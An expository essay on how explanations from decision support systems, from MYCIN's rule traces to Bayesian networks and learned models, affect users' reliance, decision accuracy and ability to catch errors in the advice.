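# Explanations in decision support: how they affect users' decisions and expose faults in the model

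## Decision support systems and the demand for explanation

A decision support system is a computer system that advises a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to choose treatments, and managers use them to plan production or investments. Druzdzel and Flynn's encyclopedia article *Decision Support Systems* defines these systems loosely as interactive programs that help users with judgment and choice. The system's advice is its output for a particular case, such as a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommended action. Some systems also give an explanation, which is information about why they produced the advice.

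Researchers have argued since the 1970s that systems should explain their advice. The usual argument is that people who can see the reasons behind the advice will recognise whether it is sound, and will therefore decide better than people who see the advice alone. Explanations may also teach users about the subject or about where the system tends to fail, and an expert who reads one may notice a factual error in the system.

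People want advice because unaided judgment is often poor. Druzdzel and Flynn point to evidence that it falls well short of optimal and deteriorates with complexity and stress. Their example is a factory that adds a third shift. Output might rise by about 50%, but the financial result also depends on wages, machine wear, maintenance, supplies and future demand, and few people can work out in their heads how these interact.

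Physicians keep the decision partly because they answer morally and legally for what they do to a patient. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter from a Stanford group that built one of the first medical systems, infers from this that they must understand a program's recommendation well enough to accept responsibility for acting on it. American law now draws a similar line. A 2016 statute excludes certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the FDA, the US drug and device regulator. One criterion, listed in the law firm Covington's summary *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software should enable health professionals to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not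 rely primarily on it. Physicians also keep the decision because they may know something about the case that nobody entered into the computer.

### A medical example

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with signs of bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The doctor has to choose an antibiotic that suits the organism causing it. A laboratory can identify the organism by growing it from a sample, but that usually takes 24 to 48 hours or more, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, and a very sick patient cannot wait. On the first day the doctor has only early findings, such as the organism's shape and its gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative. If the laboratory reports a gram-negative coccus, or round bacterium, a decision support system advises the doctor to treat for *Neisseria*, the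 genus that includes a common cause of meningitis.

The system computes its advice from the findings using a domain model, which is its representation of the subject. MYCIN, the Stanford group's program for choosing antibiotics, had a rule for this situation. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives the rule in English. If the organism is gram-negative and its shape is coccus, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion when the conditions definitely hold.

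Such advice can be wrong because the domain model is faulty, for instance if its author left out another organism that looks the same. It can also be wrong when the model is correct but the input is not, for instance if a technician misread the stain.

### Kinds of domain model

MYCIN's model consisted of if-then rules that programmers wrote with the help of specialists. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, chained the rules together. It mostly worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, by looking for rules that could settle it and asking the doctor for the facts those rules needed. Programs that use such a store of knowledge to give specialist-level advice are called expert systems.

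A **Bayesian network** is a graph of variables whose links carry conditional probabilities, used to update beliefs from evidence. As an invented example for the meningitis case, suppose 30% of comparable patients have *Neisseria*, and the laboratory reports a gram-negative coccus for 90% of those patients and 5% of the others. The probability of *Neisseria* given such a report is (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 0.89. Unlike MYCIN's 0.8, this figure depends on how common the infection is among comparable patients.

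Treatment usually involves a series of choices, which a **Markov decision process** (MDP) can model. An MDP has states (the patient's condition and the results so far), actions (start a drug, switch drugs, wait for the culture), probabilities of moving between states after each action, and rewards that express how good or bad each outcome is. A program uses these to compute which action in each state gives the highest expected total reward.

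**Models learned from data** are trained by adjusting numerical weights until their predictions fit the records of past patients, without anyone writing down the medical knowledge. A model may have millions of weights that mean little to a reader, so explanations often use feature attribution, which scores how much each input (here the stain, the shape and the patient's age) contributed to the prediction.

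**Language models** also have learned weights, but they are trained on very large amounts of text. A doctor can describe the patient in ordinary sentences and get advice and reasons in the same form. The model generates those reasons as text too, and showing that they match the computation that produced the advice requires separate evidence.

### What a system can explain

Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, define explaining something as presenting it so that the receiver understands it, learns about it and finds the account satisfactory. They distinguish three things a system might explain: the evidence in the case, the contents of the model, and the reasoning that leads from one to the other.

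Explaining the evidence means finding the hypothesis that accounts for the findings. For the meningitis patient, this would be an infection that produces both the symptoms and the gram-negative cocci in the sample. Explaining the model means displaying what it contains, such as every rule that can conclude *Neisseria*, and doesn't require a patient. Explaining the reasoning means showing how the system reached its conclusion for this patient: the two laboratory findings, the rule that connects them to *Neisseria*, and the strength of the conclusion. Lacave and Diez extend this last category to conclusions the system did not reach and to hypothetical questions, such as what it would have advised if the stain had been positive.

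The distinction matters because different doubts call for different explanations. A doctor who suspects that a stain was misread needs to see the reasoning, which shows that the advice depends on the stain. A specialist who suspects that the rules omit an organism needs to see the model. Even seeing the whole model may not settle such a question. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the Stanford group's book on MYCIN, concedes that the program's rules did not distinguish causal claims ("streptomycin can cause deafness") from definitions, rules of thumb or chance associations at a single hospital. Someone reading a rule could see which conclusion it drew from which conditions, but often could not see why the conclusion followed.

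The scheme fits some models better than others. Lacave and Diez note that finding a hypothesis for the evidence is the core activity of rule-based expert systems, so it is not counted as an extra explanation facility. In Bayesian networks it does count, and the reasoning is the hard part to explain. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) attributes this difficulty to the method itself, because the network follows the rules of probability, whereas some other systems imitate human reasoning. In *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, Derks and de Waal (2021) add the explanation of decisions as a category. A doctor may accept that *Neisseria* has a probability of 0.89 and still want to know why that is high enough to start treatment.

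### MYCIN and the survey of physicians

The Stanford group began MYCIN in the early 1970s, when the misuse of antibiotics was attracting wide attention. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 study of 340 hospital patients receiving them. A panel of experts judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. In its grant application of October 1973, the group promised a program that would advise on therapy and justify its recommendations.

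MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who developed the program for his doctorate, had added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code. At the weekly meetings, the group realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. At about the same time, G. Anthony Gorry of MIT, who had built a program for diagnosing kidney failure, published an essay that the group found decisive. He argued that experts could use and improve such a program directly only if it could explain its actions in terms they understood, so that they could correct a faulty step. The group then expanded the debugging command to show traces of the program's rules. Its members went on to build TEIRESIAS, which helped experts correct the rules, and GUIDON, which used the rules to teach students.

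*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The list does not explicitly include better decisions. Persuasion can help or harm decisions, since a persuasive explanation of wrong advice makes the decision worse.

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) provided evidence that physicians wanted explanations. Teach and Shortliffe sent a questionnaire to everyone registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, and 85 physicians, 90% of those registered, filled it in. For comparison, they also wrote to a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated community physicians, of whom 61 (41%) replied. As part of the questionnaire, the 146 physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able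 to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

| A consultation system should... | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| be portable and flexible, for access at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
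| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 | 1.13 |

Physicians ranked explanation first among their demands of a system and did not insist that it never make mistakes. Their ratings of these demands did not differ noticeably between subgroups. When half of the tutorial's participants answered again afterwards, the average rating had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance was the same.

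Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians "will reject a system that dogmatically offers advice", even an accurate one. This goes beyond their data, because the respondents rated statements about systems that most of them had never used, and were not asked how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. The sample was also local and largely academic. In a footnote, Teach and Shortliffe decline to generalise with certainty to the nation's physicians, although in their recommendations they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. The survey is good evidence that these physicians wanted explanations, but it did not test whether explanations would improve their decisions.

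### Decision quality, reliance and trust

Decision quality is how good the person's final decision is by a standard independent of the person and the system. Where each case has a known answer, researchers usually measure it as accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. Medicine often lacks a single right answer, so Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) used expert ratings in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. They collected prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases from MYCIN, from eight doctors and students at Stanford, and from the patients' treatment records. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a program. The specialists judged MYCIN's therapy acceptable in 65% of ratings, against an average of 55.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists and 30% for a medical student.

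Yu and colleagues evaluated the quality of MYCIN's advice but did not study physicians who consulted the program. The group never carried out its plan to test MYCIN on hospital wards. To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experimenter has to compare users who see advice with an explanation to users who see the same advice without one (AI-only support).

Reliance means following the system's advice in one's own decision. A doctor over-relies on the system by following wrong advice that resulted from a technician misreading the stain, and under-relies on it by rejecting correct advice to treat for *Neisseria*. Lacave and Diez argue for explanation because, without it, users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would be reluctant to accept a right one.

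Decision accuracy alone can hide whether an explanation helps users tell good advice from bad. Suppose a system gives correct advice in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a user who can't tell good advice from bad accepts 70% of it. The user follows 56 correct and 14 wrong recommendations and rejects 6 wrong ones, so 62 decisions are right. If an explanation only makes the advice more convincing, and the user accepts 90% of it just as indiscriminately, 74 decisions are right. Accuracy improves on average because the system is usually right, but the user judges the advice no better and now follows 18 wrong recommendations instead of 14, which is an increase in over-reliance.

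For this reason, many experimenters ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two measures that use the first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the right answer when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start, where it is impossible to tell whether the advice had any influence.

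Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is behaviour that an observer can record case by case. The two can easily differ. A nurse may distrust a system but have to follow it anyway, and a user may trust one highly because it tends to agree with them. Satisfaction with an explanation is also an attitude, and Lacave and Diez include it in their definition of explaining, so an explanation can meet their definition without helping anyone to decide.

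Raees and Papangelis observe that research on people working with AI advice has mainly measured trust. They reviewed 22 studies that did measure appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Twenty of these also collected subjective ratings, most often of users' confidence in their decisions. Such ratings are easy to gather and can show whether people would welcome a system, but Raees and Papangelis stress that a high trust score does not show whether users followed the right advice.

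## Why an explanation should lead to a better decision

Ever since MYCIN, researchers had taken it for granted that expert systems should explain themselves. According to *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, an article from 1996, they had no theory to justify it. Written out in full, the usual argument runs as follows:

1. The system's advice is sometimes wrong.
2. The user knows relevant things that the model does not.
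3. The explanation shows what the advice rests on.
4. The user can therefore compare the explanation with what they know, accept sound advice and reject unsound advice.

Suppose the doctor treating the meningitis patient knows that the laboratory has had trouble with its stains that week, but the program has no record of this. The program advises treatment for *Neisseria*, and its explanation lists the gram stain as one of the two findings behind the conclusion. The doctor can now see that the advice depends on a doubtful result, and can repeat the stain or choose a drug that covers other organisms. Without the explanation, the doctor would know that the stain was doubtful but not whether the advice depended on it. An explanation can also keep the doctor from rejecting good advice. If it showed that the program had relied on a culture instead, the doctor could disregard the trouble with the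 stains and follow the advice.

The argument can fail at any of its four steps. If the system is far more accurate than the user, it makes few errors for the user to catch, and each attempt to catch one risks rejecting good advice. If the user knows nothing that the model lacks, they have little to compare the explanation with. Some explanations do not describe how the system reached its advice, so they cannot show what the advice is based on. Even an accurate explanation does not help users who don't check it, or who find it convincing whether or not the advice is right.

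### What prompts a user to ask

Suermondt and Cooper, in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, suggest that people ask for an explanation when a conclusion surprises them. They list four possible causes of surprise:

- There are so many findings that the user cannot judge their combined effect without knowing which matter most.
- The findings conflict, so their combined effect differs from what the user expected.
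- The user does not understand the chain of reasoning that links the findings to the conclusion.
- The user and the developers of the model disagree about what the findings imply.

Only the disagreement with the developers suggests the model may be wrong. In the other three situations the user has missed something, and a good explanation should persuade them to accept the advice. Suermondt and Cooper wanted their program INSITE both to expose faults in the model and to persuade users who had missed something. It improved diagnoses in a small experiment on anaesthesia.

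However, a user who questions a program only when its answer is surprising will miss some errors. A doctor who already suspects *Neisseria* has no reason to question a program that gives the same diagnosis, even if both diagnoses are wrong because of the same bad stain.

### Verifying and ratifying

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) distinguished users who want to verify a conclusion, by checking the steps that led to it, from users who want to ratify it, by satisfying themselves that it is credible whatever steps the system took. They argued that the explanations of the time were little more than traces of the program's problem-solving steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its end users. An engineer looking for a faulty rule has to check the steps, but a doctor with a patient waiting may only want to know whether the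 conclusion makes medical sense.

One proposal was to have a separate program construct the explanation. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) says that if the system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explanation could substitute a simpler one that supports the same solution. He thinks human experts do something similar, remembering only part of how they solved a problem and filling in the rest from textbooks and other knowledge.

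This undermines the premise that an explanation shows the basis for the advice. A program might conclude *Neisseria* from a misread stain but justify the conclusion by the patient's age and symptoms, and the doctor would never learn that the stain mattered. Such an explanation can still expose an error if the explaining program sometimes fails to find a good justification. Wick suggests that trying to justify rules a system has learned from experience may reveal exceptions that the learning missed. But if the program can make a plausible case for any conclusion, the user learns nothing from the fact that it has made one.

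### The arithmetic of accepting and rejecting advice

Take a choice with two options, so that rejecting wrong advice always means choosing correctly. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *r* the share of right advice that the user accepts, and *o* the share of wrong advice that the user overrides. The user decides correctly by accepting right advice or overriding wrong advice, so

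accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*o*

With *a* = 0.8, *r* = 0.8 and *o* = 0.4, accuracy is 0.64 + 0.08 = 0.72. If an explanation makes all the advice more convincing, so that *r* rises to 0.9 and *o* falls to 0.25, accuracy becomes 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77. The user makes better decisions on average but catches 5 of the 20 errors in every 100 cases instead of 8. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that accuracy can rise merely because people follow more of the advice, as it did for the indiscriminate user described earlier.

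The user accepted 76% of the advice before the explanation and 87% after it. Someone who accepted the same shares at random would have scored 0.656 before and 0.722 after, so following more advice accounts for a gain of 0.066. The user also became worse at judging which advice to accept, which reduced that gain by 0.016.

Whether the explanation helps also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In every 100 cases, the explanation prevents 8 rejections of right advice and adds 3 acceptances of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice is more than 8/3 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, as it might be when the advice is to leave an infection untreated, the explanation does more harm than good even though it raises accuracy.

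We can't judge people's decisions only by how often they follow the advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who follows it two-thirds of the time. The user's accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow.

There is a harder test than improving on unexplained advice. In the example, someone who followed every recommendation would score 0.8, which is better than the user managed with or without the explanation. To beat the advice alone, the user needs *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*o* > *a*, which rearranges to

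*o* > *a*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *a*)

To be more accurate than the advice alone, a user has to make more correct overrides than wrong ones. When the advice is right 80% of the time, a user who accepts 90% of the right advice (*r* = 0.9) has to reject more than 40% of the wrong advice (*o* > 0.4). At *r* = 0.8, *o* has to exceed 0.8. If *r* stays fixed below 1, this threshold rises as the advice improves, until no user can meet it. For example, if the advice is right 95% of the time and the user rejects a tenth of the right advice, catching every error gives an accuracy of only 90.5%, below the 95% from always following the advice.

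The example also shows a problem with how researchers usually describe reliance. With the explanation, 15 of the user's 23 mistakes come from following wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance, yet the user would do better by following the system every time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published experiments and propose comparing users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the user's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling users how accurate the system is might be enough to reduce reliance loss, so the argument for explanations is mainly that they could reduce discrimination loss.

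*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a pattern similar to the worked example. In a task called RAVEN, people who saw explanations from a language model often agreed with correct predictions, but recovered from incorrect ones less often than people given any other kind of support. The differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence at most. In a separate experiment on the same task, showing people the prediction improved their accuracy, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

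### What an explanation is worth to an ideal user

Decision theorists value information by how much it would improve the decisions of an ideal user. This user knows the probability of each state of the world given everything they can see, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Extra information cannot hurt this user because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, they can always ignore it and act as before. Real people, however, may misread it or give it too much weight.

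Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the example of a physician deciding whether to perform a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and, say, 0.5 for doing nothing, so a biopsy is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 0.5. Suppose 40% of similar patients have the disease. An ideal physician who knows only this never performs a biopsy and gets 0.5 on average. A scan that divides the patients into two equal groups, with a 70% and a 10% chance of disease, raises the average to (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, so the scan is worth 0.1. If the chances were 45% and 35%, the scan would be worth nothing, because the physician would still not biopsy anyone.

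Guo and colleagues then prove a result that seems to defeat the argument for explanation. If a program computes the explanation from the inputs and the prediction, and the user can see both, the explanation adds nothing to the ideal user's expected payoff. The inputs and the prediction already determine the explanation, so it cannot help the user distinguish cases that looked alike without it. An ideal doctor who has seen the stain, the organism's shape and the advice already knows everything that a list of those findings could imply about the organism. This holds even if the doctor also has private information, since an ideal doctor would already have combined it with the rest.

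By the same reasoning, the prediction also adds nothing for an ideal user who sees all the inputs. Predictions can still help doctors, because the ideal user has abilities that no doctor has, such as knowing the true probability of disease given any possible scan. The proof helps narrow down how an explanation could benefit a user. The explanation might reveal inputs the user had not seen, or help the user draw conclusions from inputs they had seen but not fully understood.

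Guo and colleagues also compare people in real experiments with the ideal user. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They did badly without help, so they had a lot of room to improve. Accuracy was 0.10 higher when the words that mattered most to the model were highlighted than when people had no explanation. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 0.07. Random highlights contain no information about the basis for the model's advice, so much of the benefit may have had some other cause. In another experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people were not already using, and the changes in accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. This may be part of the reason why studies that pool many experiments have found that explanations have little effect on decisions.

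Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation is useful only if it lets the user verify the advice. Guo and colleagues reply that information can help without doing so. For example, a warning that the system is often wrong doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is right, but it may prompt a doctor to give more weight to information the system did not have.

### The cost of checking

Unlike the ideal user, real users need time and effort to check an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit when they choose whether to do the task themselves, check the advice, or accept it unchecked. If checking the explanation is about as much work as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think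 this is why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. In one of them, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the explanation took roughly as much effort as reading the passage.

As a simplified example, suppose 20% of the advice is wrong, checking reveals half of the errors, and avoiding an error is worth $10 to the user. Checking a recommendation is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $10 = $1, and a user whose time and effort cost more than that will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation that is quicker to read can make checking worthwhile, and so can higher stakes. If the system improves until only 5% of its advice is wrong, a check is worth just 25 cents. Users of very accurate systems therefore have good reason to stop checking, which leaves the remaining errors uncaught.

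Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance more on harder tasks, and that people would over-rely less when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer paid more. They tested this with mazes. The system suggested an exit and highlighted a path to it as the explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where tracing a path was much easier than finding one, but made no difference in the smaller ones.

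Making an explanation easier to check helps only if checking it can reveal whether the advice is wrong. In the maze task it can, because anyone who traces the path without hitting a wall knows that the exit is right. Medical explanations rarely offer this kind of proof. A doctor can confirm that the stain was gram-negative and that the rule is sensible, but the patient may still have a different infection.

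### The user's model, the system's model and the truth

*How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations* (Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues, 2009) addresses managers' tendency to undervalue good systems, whereas the discussion so far has been about using explanations to catch a system's mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems* (2006), cites a report that only 5 to 6% of retailers used price-optimisation models, while most preferred to set prices by gut feeling.

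They distinguish three models of the same subject: the user's mental model, the model inside the system, and the true process that generates events. There is a gap between each pair. In one of their examples, a manager chooses which customers should receive a mailing, based on how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. The manager has a rough idea of how much each factor matters, the system has its own weights, and the customers' behaviour depends on the true weights.

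Suppose recent purchases should have a weight of 50%, but the system gives them 45% and the manager gives them 20%. If an explanation persuades the manager to adopt the system's weight, the manager's error falls from 30 points to 5. But if the system's weight were 10% and the manager's 40%, adopting the system's weight would increase the error from 10 points to 40. Moving users towards the system's model reliably moves them towards the truth only if that model is close to the truth. Kayande and colleagues state that they assume the system's model is close to the truth, and they controlled for this in their experiment. They found that users changed their mental models substantially only when the system showed them both how much better they could do and how to correct their weights.

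Explaining a system so that users adopt its model comes close to assuming that its advice is always right, and it can conflict with the aim of catching errors. A manager who has fully adopted the system's model will make the same mistakes as the system, and an explanation based on that model will look correct to the manager. To catch errors, users must keep some knowledge or judgment that is independent of the system.

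### When a person and a system beat either alone

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out formal conditions for synergy, which they define as a final decision that is more accurate on average than both the person's unaided judgment and the system's advice. They consider yes-or-no questions where the person gives an answer, sees the advice, and then makes a final decision. If the person never departs from an answer that both of them agree on, only disagreements matter, and synergy requires two things:

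- **Human correction:** when the person sticks to their own answer against the advice, they are right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the person switches to the system's answer, the switch is right more often than wrong.

Together, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for synergy. The condition for human correction is the earlier one, that correct overrides must outnumber wrong ones, applied to cases where the person initially disagreed with the model. If people sometimes reject an answer that they and the model had both reached, synergy is still possible, provided the net gain from each kind of correction exceeds the net loss from those rejections.

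Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against data from seven studies of clinicians using real or simulated AI advice. The last two columns give the number of cases in which clinicians kept their own answer despite contrary advice.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Kept own answer, right | Kept own answer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 |
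| Heart ECG | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 |

Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, but human correction held only in the last three. Those three were also the only studies that showed synergy and the only ones in which the clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

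Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the main problem in the four failures was clinicians' reluctance to accept corrections. In those studies, clinicians who started out wrong switched to the right advice only 16% to 41% of the time, while those who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice about 85% to 91% of the time. An explanation would therefore have helped most by persuading clinicians to accept sound advice. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it.

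The seven datasets cannot show whether explanations would do this, because the analysis does not compare explained advice with unexplained advice. Campagner and colleagues are wary of explanations that support the system's answer, since these may also persuade people to accept wrong advice. They prefer explanations that indicate how reliable the system is on the case at hand or present alternative hypotheses.

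## How a system builds an explanation from its model

Whether an explanation shows the user what the advice is based on, as the usual argument assumes, depends on how the system produces the explanation. A rule-based program can display the rules it used. Advice from Bayesian networks and MDPs comes from calculations that few users could follow, so a program has to select the parts that matter most. Explanations of learned models often come from a separate method that only approximates the model, and can misstate the reasons for the advice.

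### Rule traces

MYCIN recorded each consultation as a tree of goals. Under each goal, such as identifying an organism, the tree listed the question MYCIN had asked the physician or the rules it had tried. If a rule did not apply, the tree also listed the condition that had failed. When a rule needed a fact that MYCIN did not have, finding that fact became a new goal one level down. The physician could type WHY to move up the tree, towards the purpose of a question, or HOW to move down it, towards the grounds for a conclusion.

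Scott and colleagues give an example in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, and displays the rule it is trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule will conclude, with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN displays the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. The physician can also ask HOW MYCIN determined that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, and it names the rule that established this. When asked how it determined that the organism is gram-negative,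 it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

The program could translate its rules into English fairly easily because the programmers had built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a translation template. The program filled in the blanks, so the explanation matched the rule it had used. A doctor could trace the diagnosis back to a doubtful stain by asking a few HOW questions.

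When William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, he discovered that much of the reasoning behind them was missing. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason and could follow the rule without it. But a student who has seen only the rule can't weigh blackened teeth against a dangerous infection, as a doctor who knows the reason can. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example, a rule for combining carbenicillin with a second type of antibiotic, an aminoglycoside, which omits the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

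The order of MYCIN's questions was also hard to justify. The program tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If a student asked why one question came before another, the reason might only be that one rule had been entered earlier. In other cases the order reflected a medical strategy. MYCIN established that the patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, because the person who wrote the rule had put the conditions in that order. But Clancey points out that the program had no record of that person's reasons.

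William Swartout found the same gap in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program for setting doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. His paper *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* prints the program's account of how it checks a patient's calcium. If the level is above 10, the program sets the "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and adds high calcium to a list of reasons for reduction. Adding to the list is bookkeeping, and mentioning it would probably confuse a physician. The account leaves out the medical reason for the reduction, which is that high calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. Swartout compares the program to someone who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

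Swartout's (1983) remedy, described in *XPLAIN*, was to have another program write the digitalis advisor and record its reasons. He gave this program medical facts, such as that high calcium and too much digitalis can each lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening heart rhythm. He also gave it general principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient whose condition makes its harmful effects worse. Starting from the goal of administering digitalis, the program broke each goal into smaller ones until it reached steps a computer could carry out. It recorded which fact and which principle had led to each step, so a doctor who asked why the dose was lower could get a medical answer.

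This requires developers to write down much more than the system needs to give advice, and the justification is only as sound as the facts they supply. In the 1970s, Clancey's group thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he instead saw it as an account written after the fact that helps people interpret and improve the rule but doesn't prove it right.

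### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, a finding can change the probability of variables several links away, and evidence can travel along a link in either direction. Users may therefore see a probability jump without knowing which finding was responsible. Given a network and a set of findings, INSITE, a program by Suermondt and Cooper, identifies the most influential finding, separates the findings that support the result from those that conflict with it, and traces the chains of links through which each finding affects the result. The user sees these mainly on a diagram of the network, with a window of text that the program assembles from prepared fragments.

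An example in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990) shows why this is useful. Harry is visiting a new acquaintance and starts to sneeze. He may be getting a cold, or a cat in the house may have set off an allergy. He notices small paw prints on the furniture and then hears a small dog barking in the next room. In the paper's network, the probability of a cold rises from 0.08 to 0.52 after the sneeze. It falls to about 0.27 after the paw prints, which suggest a cat, and rises to 0.44 after the barking, because the dog could have left the prints.

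One way to measure how much a finding matters is to remove it, keep all the others, and calculate the probability again. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*. Applied to Harry's cold, it gives these figures:

| Finding removed | Probability of a cold without it | Contribution to the final 0.44 |
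|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | 0.08 | +0.36 |
| Barking | 0.27 | +0.17 |
| Paw prints | 0.52 | −0.08 |

Sneezing is the most influential finding, barking also supports the cold, and the paw prints conflict with it. This list would puzzle most people, because a barking dog is not on its own evidence that someone has a cold. The barking matters only because of the paw prints, so the user needs to see how the findings connect. Barking means there is a dog, and the dog accounts for the prints. That makes a cat less likely, and therefore an allergy too, so a cold becomes the better explanation for the sneezing.

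A finding may also act through several chains at once. In one network that Nyberg and colleagues designed, finding that a person uses a certain sunscreen raises the probability that they have a skin condition by 28 percentage points. Most people who use the sunscreen have been to a particular beach, which can cause the condition, and this chain adds 32 points. The sunscreen itself protects slightly against the condition, which subtracts 4 points. Nyberg and colleagues calculate such figures by comparing the result with and without a given link.

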